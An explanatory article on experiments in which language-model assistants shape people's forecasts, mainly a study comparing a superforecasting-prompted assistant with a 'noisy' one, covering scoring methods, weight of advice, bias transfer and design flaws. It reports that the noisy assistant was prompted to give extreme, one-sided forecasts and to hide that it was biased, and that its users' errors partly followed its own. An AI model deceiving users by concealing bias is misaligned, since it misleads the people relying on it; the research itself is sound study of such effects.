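# Experiments in which language-model assistants change people's forecasts

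## What do these experiments measure?

In an experiment on AI-assisted forecasting, researchers let people consult an assistant before predicting something, then compare their predictions with those of people who had a different assistant or none. An assistant here is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), usually consulted by chat. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known of these experiments, called the main experiment below. The researchers recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and gave each of them one of three assistants: one told to forecast well, one told to forecast badly, and a weaker model told not to forecast at all.

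The participants make judgmental forecasts, in which they weigh what they know and give a number. In statistical forecasting, an algorithm instead extends a series of past data. A participant's forecast can be a probability (a 30% chance that inflation reaches some level within a year) or a quantity (how many barrels of oil a national reserve will hold in December). Forecasting tournaments have identified a small group of people with unusually good records, known as superforecasters, and much of the standard advice on forecasting comes from studying their habits.

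A big advantage of real forecasting questions is that a language model can't have memorised the answers from its training text, as it may have with a quiz. Nobody yet knows next month's exchange rate, for example. The drawback is that experimenters have to wait for the answers and usually end up with few questions. So a lot of research on how people take advice from AI uses quizzes, estimates or invented cases with a fixed answer, and it's an open question how far those results apply to forecasting.

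Good forecasters tend to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. One warm-up question in the main experiment was whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would strike anywhere in the world in the next five weeks or so. Earthquakes of that size happen almost every day, so the base rate alone puts the answer very near 100%. A forecaster who starts instead from how alarming a large earthquake sounds will be far off, a mistake psychologists call base rate neglect.

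### One model, two assistants

The good and bad assistants in the main experiment were both OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and differed only in their system prompts. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, normally hidden from the user, and it is part of the input for every reply the model generates.

The prompt for the superforecasting assistant described an experienced forecaster who finds similar past events, starts from their base rate, adjusts for what is special about the case, lays out evidence on both sides and gives a range of uncertainty. The prompt for the "noisy" assistant called for extreme personal views, no base rates, no admitted uncertainty and only the evidence that fits those views. It also included the instruction "try to hide that you are biased and a bad forecaster". When Schoenegger and colleagues put their questions directly to both assistants,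 the superforecasting assistant was off by about 20% on the number of migrants arriving in Europe across the Mediterranean, and the noisy assistant was off by about 471%.

The noisy prompt combines neglected base rates, certainty and one-sided arguments. If people forecast worse with that assistant, the experiment can't show which of these faults was responsible.

### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the forecast as a number *f* between 0 and 1, write the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the difference, and average over the *N* questions:

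Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives 90% to an event that happens, 60% to one that doesn't, and 20% to another that doesn't. The squared differences between the forecasts and the outcomes are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and the score is their average, about 0.14. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 no matter what happens.

The squaring is there for a reason. If a person believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *f*, the score they should expect is

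*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and this is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Honesty is therefore the best policy: a person who believes 70% and reports 100% raises their expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. Prizes can spoil the incentive, because in a contest that pays only the winner an extreme guess may be the best bet. Schoenegger and colleagues drew three prize-winners at random from the ten most accurate participants in order to blunt this.

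A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The most common calibration error is overconfidence, which means stating more certainty than one's accuracy warrants, such as saying 90% about things that happen 70% of the time. Calibration is only one part of forecasting skill, because someone who says 50% about every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, yet gives no information about which events are more likely. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts, which measure miscalibration, how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and how uncertain the questions were to begin with.

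Comparing scores across studies is risky when the questions differ. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.208 on the questions in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). The same model scored 0.046 on thirty questions from a real-money prediction market in Ming's small pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026). Most of that gap presumably comes from the questions. A much smaller gap can separate the best human forecasters from ordinary ones on the same questions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites 2024 figures from another set of questions, where superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public scored 0.121, a difference of 0.025.

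The Brier score doesn't work for a question like "how many commercial flights will be in operation on December 31?". Here the natural measure is absolute error, the plain distance between the forecast and the true value. If 25,000 migrants arrive and the forecast was 20,000, the error is 5,000. All six main questions in the main experiment were of this kind. (A single number also carries no stated certainty, so those answers can't reveal whether an assistant made people overconfident.)

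Absolute errors in migrants, rubles and units of computing power can't be averaged together, so the researchers rescaled them. They trimmed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end, divided each error by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the comparison group's errors on the same question, and then capped the results at three standard deviations. If the standard deviation was 10,000 migrants, an error of 5,000 becomes a score of 0.5. Schoenegger and colleagues had planned to trim only the comparison group's errors, but they trimmed everyone's because a few extreme entries had made the group averages differ by as much as a thousandfold on some questions. That seems reasonable, but it means that a forecast a million times too high counts no worse than one that just reaches the cap.

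### Compared with whom?

A score means little apart from the questions it is based on, so these experiments rely on comparing groups of forecasters. Assigning the assistants at random makes the comparison fair, because the groups will then be alike on average in skill, effort and knowledge. If their forecasts differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the assistants.

In a pilot study, Ming sorted the people who had used a model by how they had used it, for example by copying its answer or by reasoning back and forth with it. The people who reasoned with it forecast far better. But they were also much more curious and more intellectually humble according to tests taken beforehand, so we can't tell how much of their accuracy came from the way they used the model. Ming rightly calls these comparisons descriptive.

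Even with random assignment, the meaning of a result depends on the comparison group. Comparing people who have an assistant with people who have no AI shows how much the assistant helps or hurts. Comparing two prompts on the same model shows the effect of the instructions. The main experiment compares two prompts but has no group without AI. Its control group used DaVinci-003, an older and much smaller model prompted to be helpful but give no forecasts. The researchers wanted every participant to open a chat window and engage with the questions, so that the other two groups wouldn't look better just because they had spent more time on the task. They also thought such a weak model would help participants little.

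I find the first reason persuasive in principle, but it has a price.

The control assistant differs from the other two in the strength of its model and in its refusal to forecast, so either difference, or both, could cause a gap between the groups. The study had no unaided forecasters, so its data can't rule out that all three assistants made people's forecasts worse. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely.

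The study also had no group that used GPT-4-Turbo without a special prompt, so it can't show how much the superforecasting instructions added. They may have added little. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tested many prompts on models forecasting by themselves and found mostly small changes in the Brier score. One prompt, written by a superforecaster, seemed to make the forecasts worse.

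Experiments can also compare people who have AI advice with the model working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task with known answers. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but left them 4 points below the AI alone. The paper calls an improvement on the human alone "augmentation" and an improvement on both "synergy". Experiments often find augmentation without synergy. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools 420 papers on many kinds of tasks. It finds that people with AI performed about half a standard deviation better than people alone, but about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

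### How far people move

Accuracy depends on how good the advice was as well as on what people did with it. To isolate the second, researchers often use a design called the judge-advisor system, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) lays out in three steps: the person gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. From these comes the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

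Suppose a person first puts an event at 40%, the assistant suggests 80%, and the person settles on 60%. They have moved 20 of the 40 points between their first forecast and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. A negative weight means they moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it.

The ratio can be misleading when the advice is close to the first estimate. A person who starts at 79%, hears 80% and ends at 75% gets a weight of −4, though their estimate moved only four points. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had to deal with this problem in a game where 69 participants in a university course played city managers and estimated things like the number of applications to a grant programme. The outcomes and the advice were fixed in advance,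 and the advice was only labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, so these were not forecasts of real events. After dropping cases where the advice and first estimate nearly coincided and limiting the ratio to between 0 and 1, they found average weights of 0.38 and 0.41 for two sources labelled as AI and 0.44 for the human expert. Fitting a single weight to all the answers for each source, which gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first estimate, produced 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55 from the same data. A statement like "people move 40% of the way" should therefore come with the method used to calculate it.

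The main experiment can't yield a weight of advice, because participants had the chat open from the start and never recorded a first estimate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to infer influence without one, by using the answers of a control group that saw no advice as the starting point and measuring how much closer to the advice the advised group's answers are. This method can estimate the average influence of advice but not its influence on each individual.

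The first estimate can't replace a comparison group that gets no advice, because people may also become more accurate when they get a second look at a question. In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, the average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 over the first set of rounds, but Liu and Sinchaisri caution that this before-and-after change is not an effect measured against no advice.

### Whether people can tell

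A large weight of advice can make a forecast better or worse. The person who moved from 40% to 60% improves their Brier score from 0.36 to 0.16 if the event happens, and worsens it from 0.16 to 0.36 if it doesn't. The useful question is whether people move further for good advice than for bad. This is a question of detection, which means recognising that an assistant is biased or wrong and showing it, either by saying so or by following bad advice less.

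Accuracy can rise even when people cannot tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on decisions, not forecasts, in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. With one version of the interface, people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and wrong advice 56.2% of the time. With another version, the figures were 77.4% and 64.6%. Because most of the advice was correct, following both kinds more often raised the share of trials in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice from about 62% to 67%. Their ability to tell good advice from bad had barely changed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes the same point that people who merely comply with an accurate system will do well.

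To measure whether people detect bad advice, an experimenter has to know which advice was bad and analyze those cases separately. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice, because influence can't be seen when the two agree. It measures how often people abandon a correct answer for wrong advice and how often they abandon a wrong answer for correct advice. Bad advice is harder to identify when the advice is a probability, because an 80% forecast may have been excellent even if the event didn't happen. The experimenter then needs either a long run of questions or an assistant that has been deliberately made worse.

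### Better forecasts with a worse bias

An assistant can also make people more accurate and more biased at the same time. Suppose five people are estimating a quantity whose true value is 100, and an assistant gives them all an estimate of 130. Each person moves halfway from their own estimate to the assistant's, which is a weight of advice of 0.5.

| Person | Estimate alone | Error | Estimate with assistant | Error |
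|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 115 | 15 |
| D | 140 | 40 | 135 | 35 |
| E | 180 | 80 | 155 | 55 |
| Average | 100 | 48 | 115 | 27 |

The average error falls from 48 to 27, a large improvement by the usual measure. But the five estimates, which were centred on the true value before, are now centred on a value 15 too high. This is bias transfer, in which people's forecasts take on the assistant's error, and it can't be seen from the fall in average error alone.

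The average squared error equals the square of the bias (how far the average estimate lies from the truth) plus the variance (how widely the estimates scatter around their own average). Alone, the five have a bias of 0 and a variance of 3,200. With the assistant, the squared bias rises to 225 but the variance falls to 800, so the average squared error drops from 3,200 to 1,025. Statisticians have long split forecasts into bias and noise in this way, and *Partial Information Framework* (2015) does so for human judgment. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies a related split to the Brier scores of language models, with a third component for how much real information the forecasts contain.

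Something like this may have happened in the main experiment, where the noisy assistant did better than the other two mostly because fewer of its users' forecasts were so far off that they hit the cap. People who can enter any number when forecasting the computing power of the Bitcoin network can be wrong by a factor of a million. Almost any assistant that mentions a figure of roughly the right size will help them, even one instructed to mislead.

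## How much did an assistant improve accuracy in the main experiment?

In the main experiment, people who used either GPT-4-Turbo assistant had about a quarter less forecasting error than people who used the control assistant. The noisy assistant helped about as much as the superforecasting assistant. On 21 November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues asked participants to forecast six figures that nobody could look up until the end of December. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on one of the six questions, and the choice of control group makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement.

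### From recruitment to forecast

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone earned $5, and three people won another $100 each for accuracy. The prizes averaged about 26 cents per person across the 1,152 recruits, so few people had much financial reason to think hard about their answers.

Schoenegger and colleagues preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses with an online registry before collecting data. Readers can therefore tell the planned tests from any the researchers added after seeing the results. The plan set the sample size at 492 people with the superforecasting assistant and 328 with each of the others, which the researchers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. They predicted that the superforecasting assistant would help most and that the noisy assistant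 would also beat the control.

Everyone took a short test of forecasting skill before the main task. It asked for the probability of three things happening by the end of the year: US petrol going above $4 a gallon, an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, and Mike Johnson ceasing to be Speaker of the House of Representatives. Only this short test asked about probabilities. The six answers behind the main result were all quantities:

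- the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average, an index of transport companies' share prices, on December 29
- the number of refugees and migrants arriving in Europe by sea across the Mediterranean in December
- Bitcoin's network hash rate on December 31, in terahashes per second
- the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on December 31
- the number of AI papers appearing in December on a well-known online archive of research papers
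- the exchange rate of the US dollar against the Russian ruble on December 30

The researchers wanted questions that varied in subject and difficulty and whose answers would be known soon, so that they could pay the prizes promptly. Participants read an explanation of how error would be measured and had to pass a one-question quiz on it. Then they typed a number for each forecast, with no upper or lower limit.

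Each participant also received a link to a website that looked like ChatGPT and ran one of the three assistants. They had to keep the site open and send at least one message, but could otherwise choose how much to use the assistant. The software ended a conversation after 25 messages. The researchers set this limit to stop people from using the model for their own purposes, and did not tell participants about it.

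GPT-4-Turbo was two weeks old at the time and among the strongest models available. It had no internet access, and its training text ended in April 2023, so its figures were at least seven months out of date. The superforecasting prompt included ten rules from a popular book about superforecasters co-written by Philip Tetlock, one of the experimenters, such as breaking a hard problem into easier ones and looking for the errors behind one's mistakes. Schoenegger and colleagues wrote the prompt mainly to produce well-reasoned conversations about forecasts, and less to make the model's own predictions as accurate as possible. Both prompts called for a numerical forecast.

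The prompt for the control assistant, DaVinci-003, was only two short sentences long.

After collecting the data, the researchers excluded 161 people who had failed an attention check, had never opened the link, or had opened it and done nothing more. The remaining 991 people had an average age of 43, and about half were women.

### How an error became a score

Suppose twenty people in the control group forecast the number of flights. If ten miss by 1,000, nine miss by 5,000, and one types a few extra zeros and misses by ten million, the average miss is over 500,000, which isn't close to any individual's miss.

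The first trimming step, called winsorising, limits the effect of the typing error by pulling the most extreme 5% of values at each end in to the nearest remaining value. Here 5% is one person, so the miss of ten million becomes a miss of 5,000, and the average falls to 3,000. The standard deviation of the trimmed errors is 2,000. Dividing by it turns a miss of 1,000 into a score of 0.5 and a miss of 5,000 into 2.5, and the group's average score is 1.5. Someone in another group who misses by 9,000 would score 4.5, but the second trimming step lowers that to 3.

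A person's overall error score is the average of their scores on the six questions, where a perfect forecast scores zero. Schoenegger and colleagues write of "removing" extreme values, but they evidently replaced them with less extreme ones and kept everyone's answers, because their analysis of question difficulty uses 5,946 scores, exactly six for each of the 991 people.

The preregistered plan was to do the first trimming only in the control group. Doing it in every group instead looks right, because removing the worst errors from the control group alone would have unfairly made that group look better. It's slightly puzzling that the final cap didn't limit the extreme entries that prompted the change. Perhaps the thousandfold differences between groups came from scores before the cap, or perhaps the extreme entries had inflated the standard deviation used to set it.

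The change affects how to read the abstract, where the researchers attribute the main result to their preregistered analyses. They preregistered the comparison between the groups, but not this exact scoring method.

Trimming can also hide rare, large errors that an assistant causes. If an assistant led one user in fifty to a wildly wrong figure and helped the rest a little, its group would score better on this measure, even though the assistant would be too unreliable for important decisions.

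### A quarter less error

| Assistant | Error score, all six questions | Change from control | Error score without the Bitcoin question | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | | 0.67 | |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | −24% | 0.40 | −41% |
| Noisy | 0.64 | −28% | 0.47 | −29% |

The headline figures of 24% and 28% are reductions in error. The control group's average score was 0.89 and the superforecasting group's was 0.68, and the difference of 0.21 is 24% of 0.89. The noisy group's score was 0.25 lower than the control group's, which is 28% of 0.89. (The same sum on the rounded scores without the Bitcoin question gives 40% and 30%. The published 41% and 29% presumably come from unrounded scores.)

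If either GPT-4-Turbo assistant had the same effect as the control, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The sizes of the differences are less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasting assistant's advantage is 0.14 to 0.28, or roughly 16% to 31% of the control group's error. For the noisy assistant, it is 0.17 to 0.32, or roughly 19% to 36%.

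These are differences between averages, and individuals varied much more than the groups did. Schoenegger and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each person's error from their assistant and their skill-test score. The two factors together accounted for only 7% of the variation between people.

The researchers hadn't predicted the tie between the two GPT-4-Turbo assistants. The group with the noisy assistant did better by 0.04, a difference chance could easily produce, and the confidence interval runs from 0.11 in the noisy assistant's favour to 0.03 in the superforecasting assistant's. With all six questions included, the data are consistent with at most a very small advantage from good forecasting instructions.

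When the researchers put the six questions directly to both assistants, the superforecasting assistant came closer to the truth on all of them, which suggests that the prompts did work. They conclude that the benefit to users can't come only from how well the assistant predicts. They suggest that it may come from talking with a strong model that will discuss numbers and state how uncertain they are, and from the thinking that such a conversation encourages.

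The part of this explanation about statements of uncertainty fits the noisy group badly, because the noisy assistant had instructions to acknowledge no uncertainty. The idea that people benefited from simply hearing a figure of roughly the right size fits both groups better. The researchers had the chat logs but don't report how many people asked for a figure and then entered it. That count would have helped a lot in deciding between the two explanations.

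### The Bitcoin question

Computers on the Bitcoin network compete to add the next block of transactions by making guesses, each called a hash. The hash rate is the number of guesses they make per second combined, and a terahash is a trillion hashes. Few people have a sense of how large this number is. Averaged over participants, the hash-rate question accounted for about half of the superforecasting group's total error on the six questions, and between a third and two-fifths of the total for each of the other two groups.

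Schoenegger and colleagues think that many participants misunderstood the question and that some entered the dollar price of a bitcoin, a figure in the tens of thousands. The true hash rate was in the hundreds of millions. Answers of 40 and 40,000 have almost the same absolute error, because both miss by nearly the whole true value. Users of the noisy assistant tended to enter far higher figures, which were closer to the true value.

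Schoenegger and colleagues are unsure why they did so. They report that people with the noisy assistant were at most half as likely to enter a number that could pass for a bitcoin price. The superforecasting assistant's own direct forecast was about half the true value, far closer than most of its users got, so those users must have either not asked for the figure or not entered it correctly. They may have mixed up the units. People often quote the hash rate in exahashes, which are a million times larger than terahashes, so anyone who copied such a number without converting it to terahashes would have entered one a million times too small.

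Without the Bitcoin question, the superforecasting group had the lowest error, at 0.40, followed by the noisy group at 0.47 and the control group at 0.67. The researchers had predicted this order. All three differences are statistically significant, though the difference between the two GPT-4-Turbo assistants is only modestly so (*p* = 0.024).

There's a decent case for leaving the question out. Someone who enters a price when asked for a hash rate has misread the question, and misreadings should probably not decide the result of a forecasting experiment. But people misread questions outside experiments too, and an assistant that stops them from doing so has helped them. The researchers also chose to leave the question out after seeing the results, so they label the analysis exploratory.

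The published scores for each question show that the superforecasting group has a lower average error than the noisy group, as the researchers expected, only when the Bitcoin question is removed. If any other single question is removed instead, the noisy group's average error is lower or, in one case, equal. Schoenegger and colleagues list this among the study's limitations and say that the difference between the prompts needs replication. Good forecasting instructions may well help, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

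### Did weaker forecasters gain more?

In earlier studies of consultants, customer-support agents, programmers and others, less skilled workers gained the most from AI help. Schoenegger and colleagues expected the same in forecasting. They measured skill with the three probability questions, which they scored in two ways.

The researchers ranked everybody on two scores, combined the rankings and called the top half higher-skilled. The first was the Brier score. The second measured how well participants guessed the average probability that other people in the study would give. The idea is that good forecasters also tend to be good at judging what others will say. This second score is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so lower is better. For example, if the true averages were 30%, 90% and 20%, and someone guessed 40%, 80% and 20%, the errors would be 10, 10 and 0 points and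 the score would be about 14.

The two halves benefited almost equally. The estimated difference in benefit between them was 0.004 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.001 with the noisy one, and leaving out the Bitcoin question didn't change the conclusion.

This null result is only weak evidence that the superforecasting assistant helped both halves equally. The skill test had just three questions, and with the control assistant, the higher-skilled half's error on the main task was only 0.06 lower, a difference that could easily be chance. If the test didn't separate good forecasters from bad ones, it couldn't show that one kind gained more than the other. The researchers acknowledge that their measure is noisy and can't pick out consistently excellent forecasters. The margin of error on the difference in benefit is also about 0.12 in either direction, more than half of that assistant's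 average benefit, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

The result is sensitive to small changes in scoring. In their first draft, from February 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues scored the same forecasts slightly differently, and the higher-skilled half did have significantly lower error. The superforecasting assistant reduced error by 0.24 in the lower-skilled half and by 0.15 in the higher-skilled half. They had expected the lower-skilled half to benefit more, but the difference was again not significant (*p* = 0.10).

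### Did the assistants help more on hard questions?

To learn which questions were hard, the researchers asked a random tenth of the control group, roughly thirty people, to rate each one from very easy to very difficult. They rated the questions about Mediterranean migrants and the Bitcoin hash rate hardest. Participants also made much larger errors on these two questions than on the other four.

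The superforecasting assistant reduced error by 0.25 on the four easier questions and by about 0.14 on the two harder ones. The noisy assistant reduced error by 0.23 and 0.27, respectively. Neither assistant's benefit differed significantly between easier and harder questions, although the difference for the superforecasting assistant was fairly close to significance (*p* = 0.067).

Removing the Bitcoin question leaves only one hard question, the one about migrants. The noisy assistant helped significantly less on this question than on the four easy ones, and the superforecasting assistant seemed to help somewhat more. Schoenegger and colleagues counted the superforecasting assistant's result as significant in the February draft (*p* = 0.020), but it was no longer significant after the scoring changed (*p* = 0.055). Comparing one question with four others can't show much about difficulty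 in general, because the migrant question differs from the rest in many other ways.

### The headline in 2024 and in 2025

People quote different numbers from the paper because it exists in more than one version. In the February 2024 draft, Schoenegger and colleagues reported that both types of assistant improved accuracy by 23%, or by 43% and 28% without the Bitcoin question. In the August 2024 revision, and again in the journal article (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), they reported improvements of 24% and 28% with all the questions, and 41% and 29% without the Bitcoin question.

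All versions of the paper used the same forecasts from the same 991 people. In the February draft, the average error scores were 0.82 for the control group, 0.63 for the superforecasting group and 0.60 for the group that the researchers first called "biased" and later called "noisy". The two assistant groups' scores were 23% and 27% lower than the control group's, so the draft's single headline number described only the superforecasting assistant.

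The revision apparently scaled the errors on each question differently. Dividing every error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors should give the control group's scores a standard deviation of exactly 1. That standard deviation is 1 for every question in the revision, but it ranges from 0.76 to 1.00 in the draft. Dividing the draft's scores by those standard deviations reproduces the revised scores almost exactly. Rescaling can't change the percentage improvement on any single question, because it changes all three groups' errors by the same factor. But it does change how much each question counts in the average, which was enough to move the overall improvement by a percentage point or two.

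The wording changed more than the numbers between the February draft and the revision. In the draft, the researchers described the trimming as preregistered, and they disclosed the departure from the plan only in a footnote to the revision. They also claimed in the draft that a person working with the model forecasts at a level "significantly higher than the human forecaster would have by themselves", but they had no data on that and removed the claim in the revision. They also added a section on limitations and specified in the abstract that the improvement is relative to a weaker model that gives no forecasting advice. The later wording is the better one to cite.

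### What could explain the gap

The main experiment cannot separate the effect of the control assistant's weaker model from the effect of its refusal to forecast, because it included only a strong model that forecasts and a weak model that doesn't. It would have needed two more groups: one using GPT-4-Turbo with instructions not to forecast, to measure how much people gain from a strong model's background knowledge, and one using DaVinci-003 with permission to forecast, to measure how much they gain from hearing any number at all. Schoenegger and colleagues accept this and describe their result as the combined effect of a more capable model and its willingness to reason about quantities.

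Because the experiment had no unaided group, the benefit of having an assistant could be larger or smaller than the published figures of 24% and 28%. If chatting with DaVinci-003, the control assistant, made people think a little harder about the questions, the control group did better than unaided forecasters would have, and the figures are too low. But DaVinci-003 may also have made people's forecasts worse. Its prompt ruled out only forecasts, so it could still have supplied wrong figures about the past, as older models without internet access often did. In that case the published figures are too high. The researchers expected little help from DaVinci-003 because it was roughly as capable as the chatbots that people could already use for free. This is a plausible judgment, but they didn't measure it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of forecasters on the public forecasting site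 Metaculus, lacked the same comparison and recommends a randomised experiment in which some forecasters have AI help and others have none.

Dropping people after assigning them to groups can also undo the benefits of random assignment. If impatient people gave up on one assistant more often than on another, the people left in that group would be more patient on average, and might forecast better for that reason alone. The researchers dropped 14% of their recruits and don't say how many came from each group. They did this so that everyone in the analysis would have actually used an assistant, and they had preregistered the rule.

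The danger seems small here. The three websites looked identical, so a person who never sent a message could not know which assistant they had, and could hardly have left because of it. But because of the rule, the result applies only to people who use an assistant at least once. An employer who offers one to the whole staff should expect a smaller average effect, because some of them will never open it.

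Schoenegger and colleagues mention that people on Prolific could be more or less familiar with the topics, or with chatbots, than the general public. They respond that Prolific's participants give better data than those from other recruitment sites. That addresses concerns about careless responses, but it doesn't make the participants similar to professional forecasters, who would rarely confuse a hash rate with a price and so have less to gain from an assistant that clears up such confusion.

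The small number of questions is a harder objection to answer. With 991 people, the experiment measures the assistants' effect on these six questions quite precisely. But the significance tests treat the questions as given, so they provide little evidence about what would happen with six different ones. The researchers chose questions on varied topics to make the results more general, which helps, but six is still a small number. Reassuringly, the improvement over the control doesn't depend on any single question. Recomputing the averages without the Bitcoin question gives the reductions already mentioned, 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the noisy one. Dropping any one of the other five questions instead gives reductions of between 18% and 24% for the superforecasting assistant and between 23% and 34% for the noisy one.

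The six questions are also similar. Each asks for a number about five or six weeks ahead, and for most of them the current value is already a good forecast, if the forecaster knows it. An assistant can therefore help a great deal by supplying the right order of magnitude. It can't help in this way with a question such as whether a government will fall by spring, because forecasters already know that the answer is a probability between 0% and 100%.

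## How much of an assistant's error passes into human forecasts?

When people receive a number as advice, roughly half of its error tends to end up in their own forecast. This estimate comes from experiments that recorded what people thought before they saw the advice. The main experiment didn't record this, so it can't be used to estimate a percentage. But its published figures show more signs of harm than its headline result suggests. When the Bitcoin question is excluded, the typical user of the noisy assistant had nearly twice the error of the typical user of the control assistant, even though the noisy group did better on average.

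### What the assistants forecast by themselves

The table shows each GPT-4-Turbo assistant's error when Schoenegger and colleagues asked it the six questions directly, followed by the average error scores of the people in all three groups. The questions are ordered from the noisy assistant's smallest error to its largest.

| Question | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Noisy assistant's own forecast | Control users' error | Superforecasting users' error | Noisy users' error |
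|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Dollar–ruble rate | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| AI papers | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Mediterranean migrants | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The noisy assistant's forecasts were too high every time. Such errors don't cancel out over many forecasts as noise does, so the researchers' original name for this assistant, "biased", describes it better. The researchers prompted it to make extreme forecasts, far from any historical trend, but didn't specify that they should be high. A quantity such as the number of migrants has much more room to rise than to fall, because it can't fall by more than 100%.

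The experiment compared an assistant with a large upward bias to the superforecasting assistant, which had a smaller, mostly downward bias. The latter was too low on five of the six questions. Some of the quantities being forecast had grown since its training text ended, so an assistant that started from past figures would tend to underestimate them.

These direct forecasts only roughly indicate what participants read in their chats. The researchers ran both models at a setting that makes replies to the same question vary, and participants asked questions in their own words, so two users of the noisy assistant could have seen quite different figures for the number of migrants.

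### Where the noisy assistant's users did worse

The two GPT-4-Turbo groups nearly tied overall because large differences on individual questions happened to offset one another. The noisy assistant's users did worse than the superforecasting assistant's users on migrants, AI papers and the ruble, and better on the share index, flights and the hash rate. Each difference is more than four standard errors, too large for chance to plausibly explain, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. The calculation assumes that the researchers excluded about the same proportion of people from each group.

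The noisy assistant's users did worse on three of the six questions, the same three on which the assistant itself was furthest off, by between 70% and 471%. If the assistant's errors had no influence on its users, this match would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The pattern is consistent with bias transfer, but the evidence is thin because there are only six questions and the pattern is visible only in hindsight.

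The noisy assistant's users had lower error than the control group on five questions. Their error was 54% lower on the share index but only 4% lower on migrants, where the assistant was least accurate. On the ruble, their error was higher, at 0.78 against 0.67. A gap of that size could easily be chance, but if the noisy assistant made average error worse on any question, one would expect it to be this one. A dollar bought about 90 rubles at the time, which many people could have guessed roughly from the news, so a suggestion of 150 was unlikely to improve their forecasts and could make them much worse.

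The published scores can't directly show whether the assistant's bias passed into people's forecasts, because they measure the size of an error but not its direction. A person who forecast 60 rubles and a person who forecast 120 would get the same score. To establish bias transfer, one would need to know whether the noisy assistant's users forecast too high on average, and by how much compared with the other groups.

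### The typical user

The average error can fall even when most people's forecasts get worse. Suppose ten people forecast with a weak assistant. Eight miss by 10 and two miss by 300, so the average miss is 68 and the median is 10. Ten other people use a biased assistant that prevents wild guesses but makes everyone miss by 30. The average miss in this second group is less than half as large as in the first, but the median is three times as large.

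The medians from the main experiment show the same pattern once the Bitcoin question is gone:

| Assistant | Median error, all six questions | Median error without the Bitcoin question | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Superforecasting | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Noisy | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The group using the noisy assistant has the lowest median error across all six questions, but by far the highest when the Bitcoin question is excluded. Without that question, its 95% confidence interval is 0.27 to 0.31, well above the control group's 0.12 to 0.18. The superforecasting assistant's advantage over the control also looks much smaller in the medians than in the averages, because a typical user of the control assistant wasn't doing badly.

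These figures are most likely medians of individual people's errors, though the paper isn't entirely clear. If so, they describe the typical user and not the accuracy of the group's combined forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues introduce them as "median forecasts", which suggests that they took the middle forecast in each group and measured its error. But they then describe taking the median of each "dependent variable", which in this study means the error score, and averaging those medians over the questions. They mention no step for turning a middle forecast into an error.

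The researchers don't report scores for the Bitcoin question separately, but they can be calculated from the two sets of medians. Subtracting five times the average over the other five questions from six times the average over all six gives a median score for the hash rate of about 2.6 in the superforecasting and control groups and about 1.1 in the noisy group. This question makes up about four-fifths of the superforecasting group's total, so the column for all six questions mostly measures whether participants could state a hash rate.

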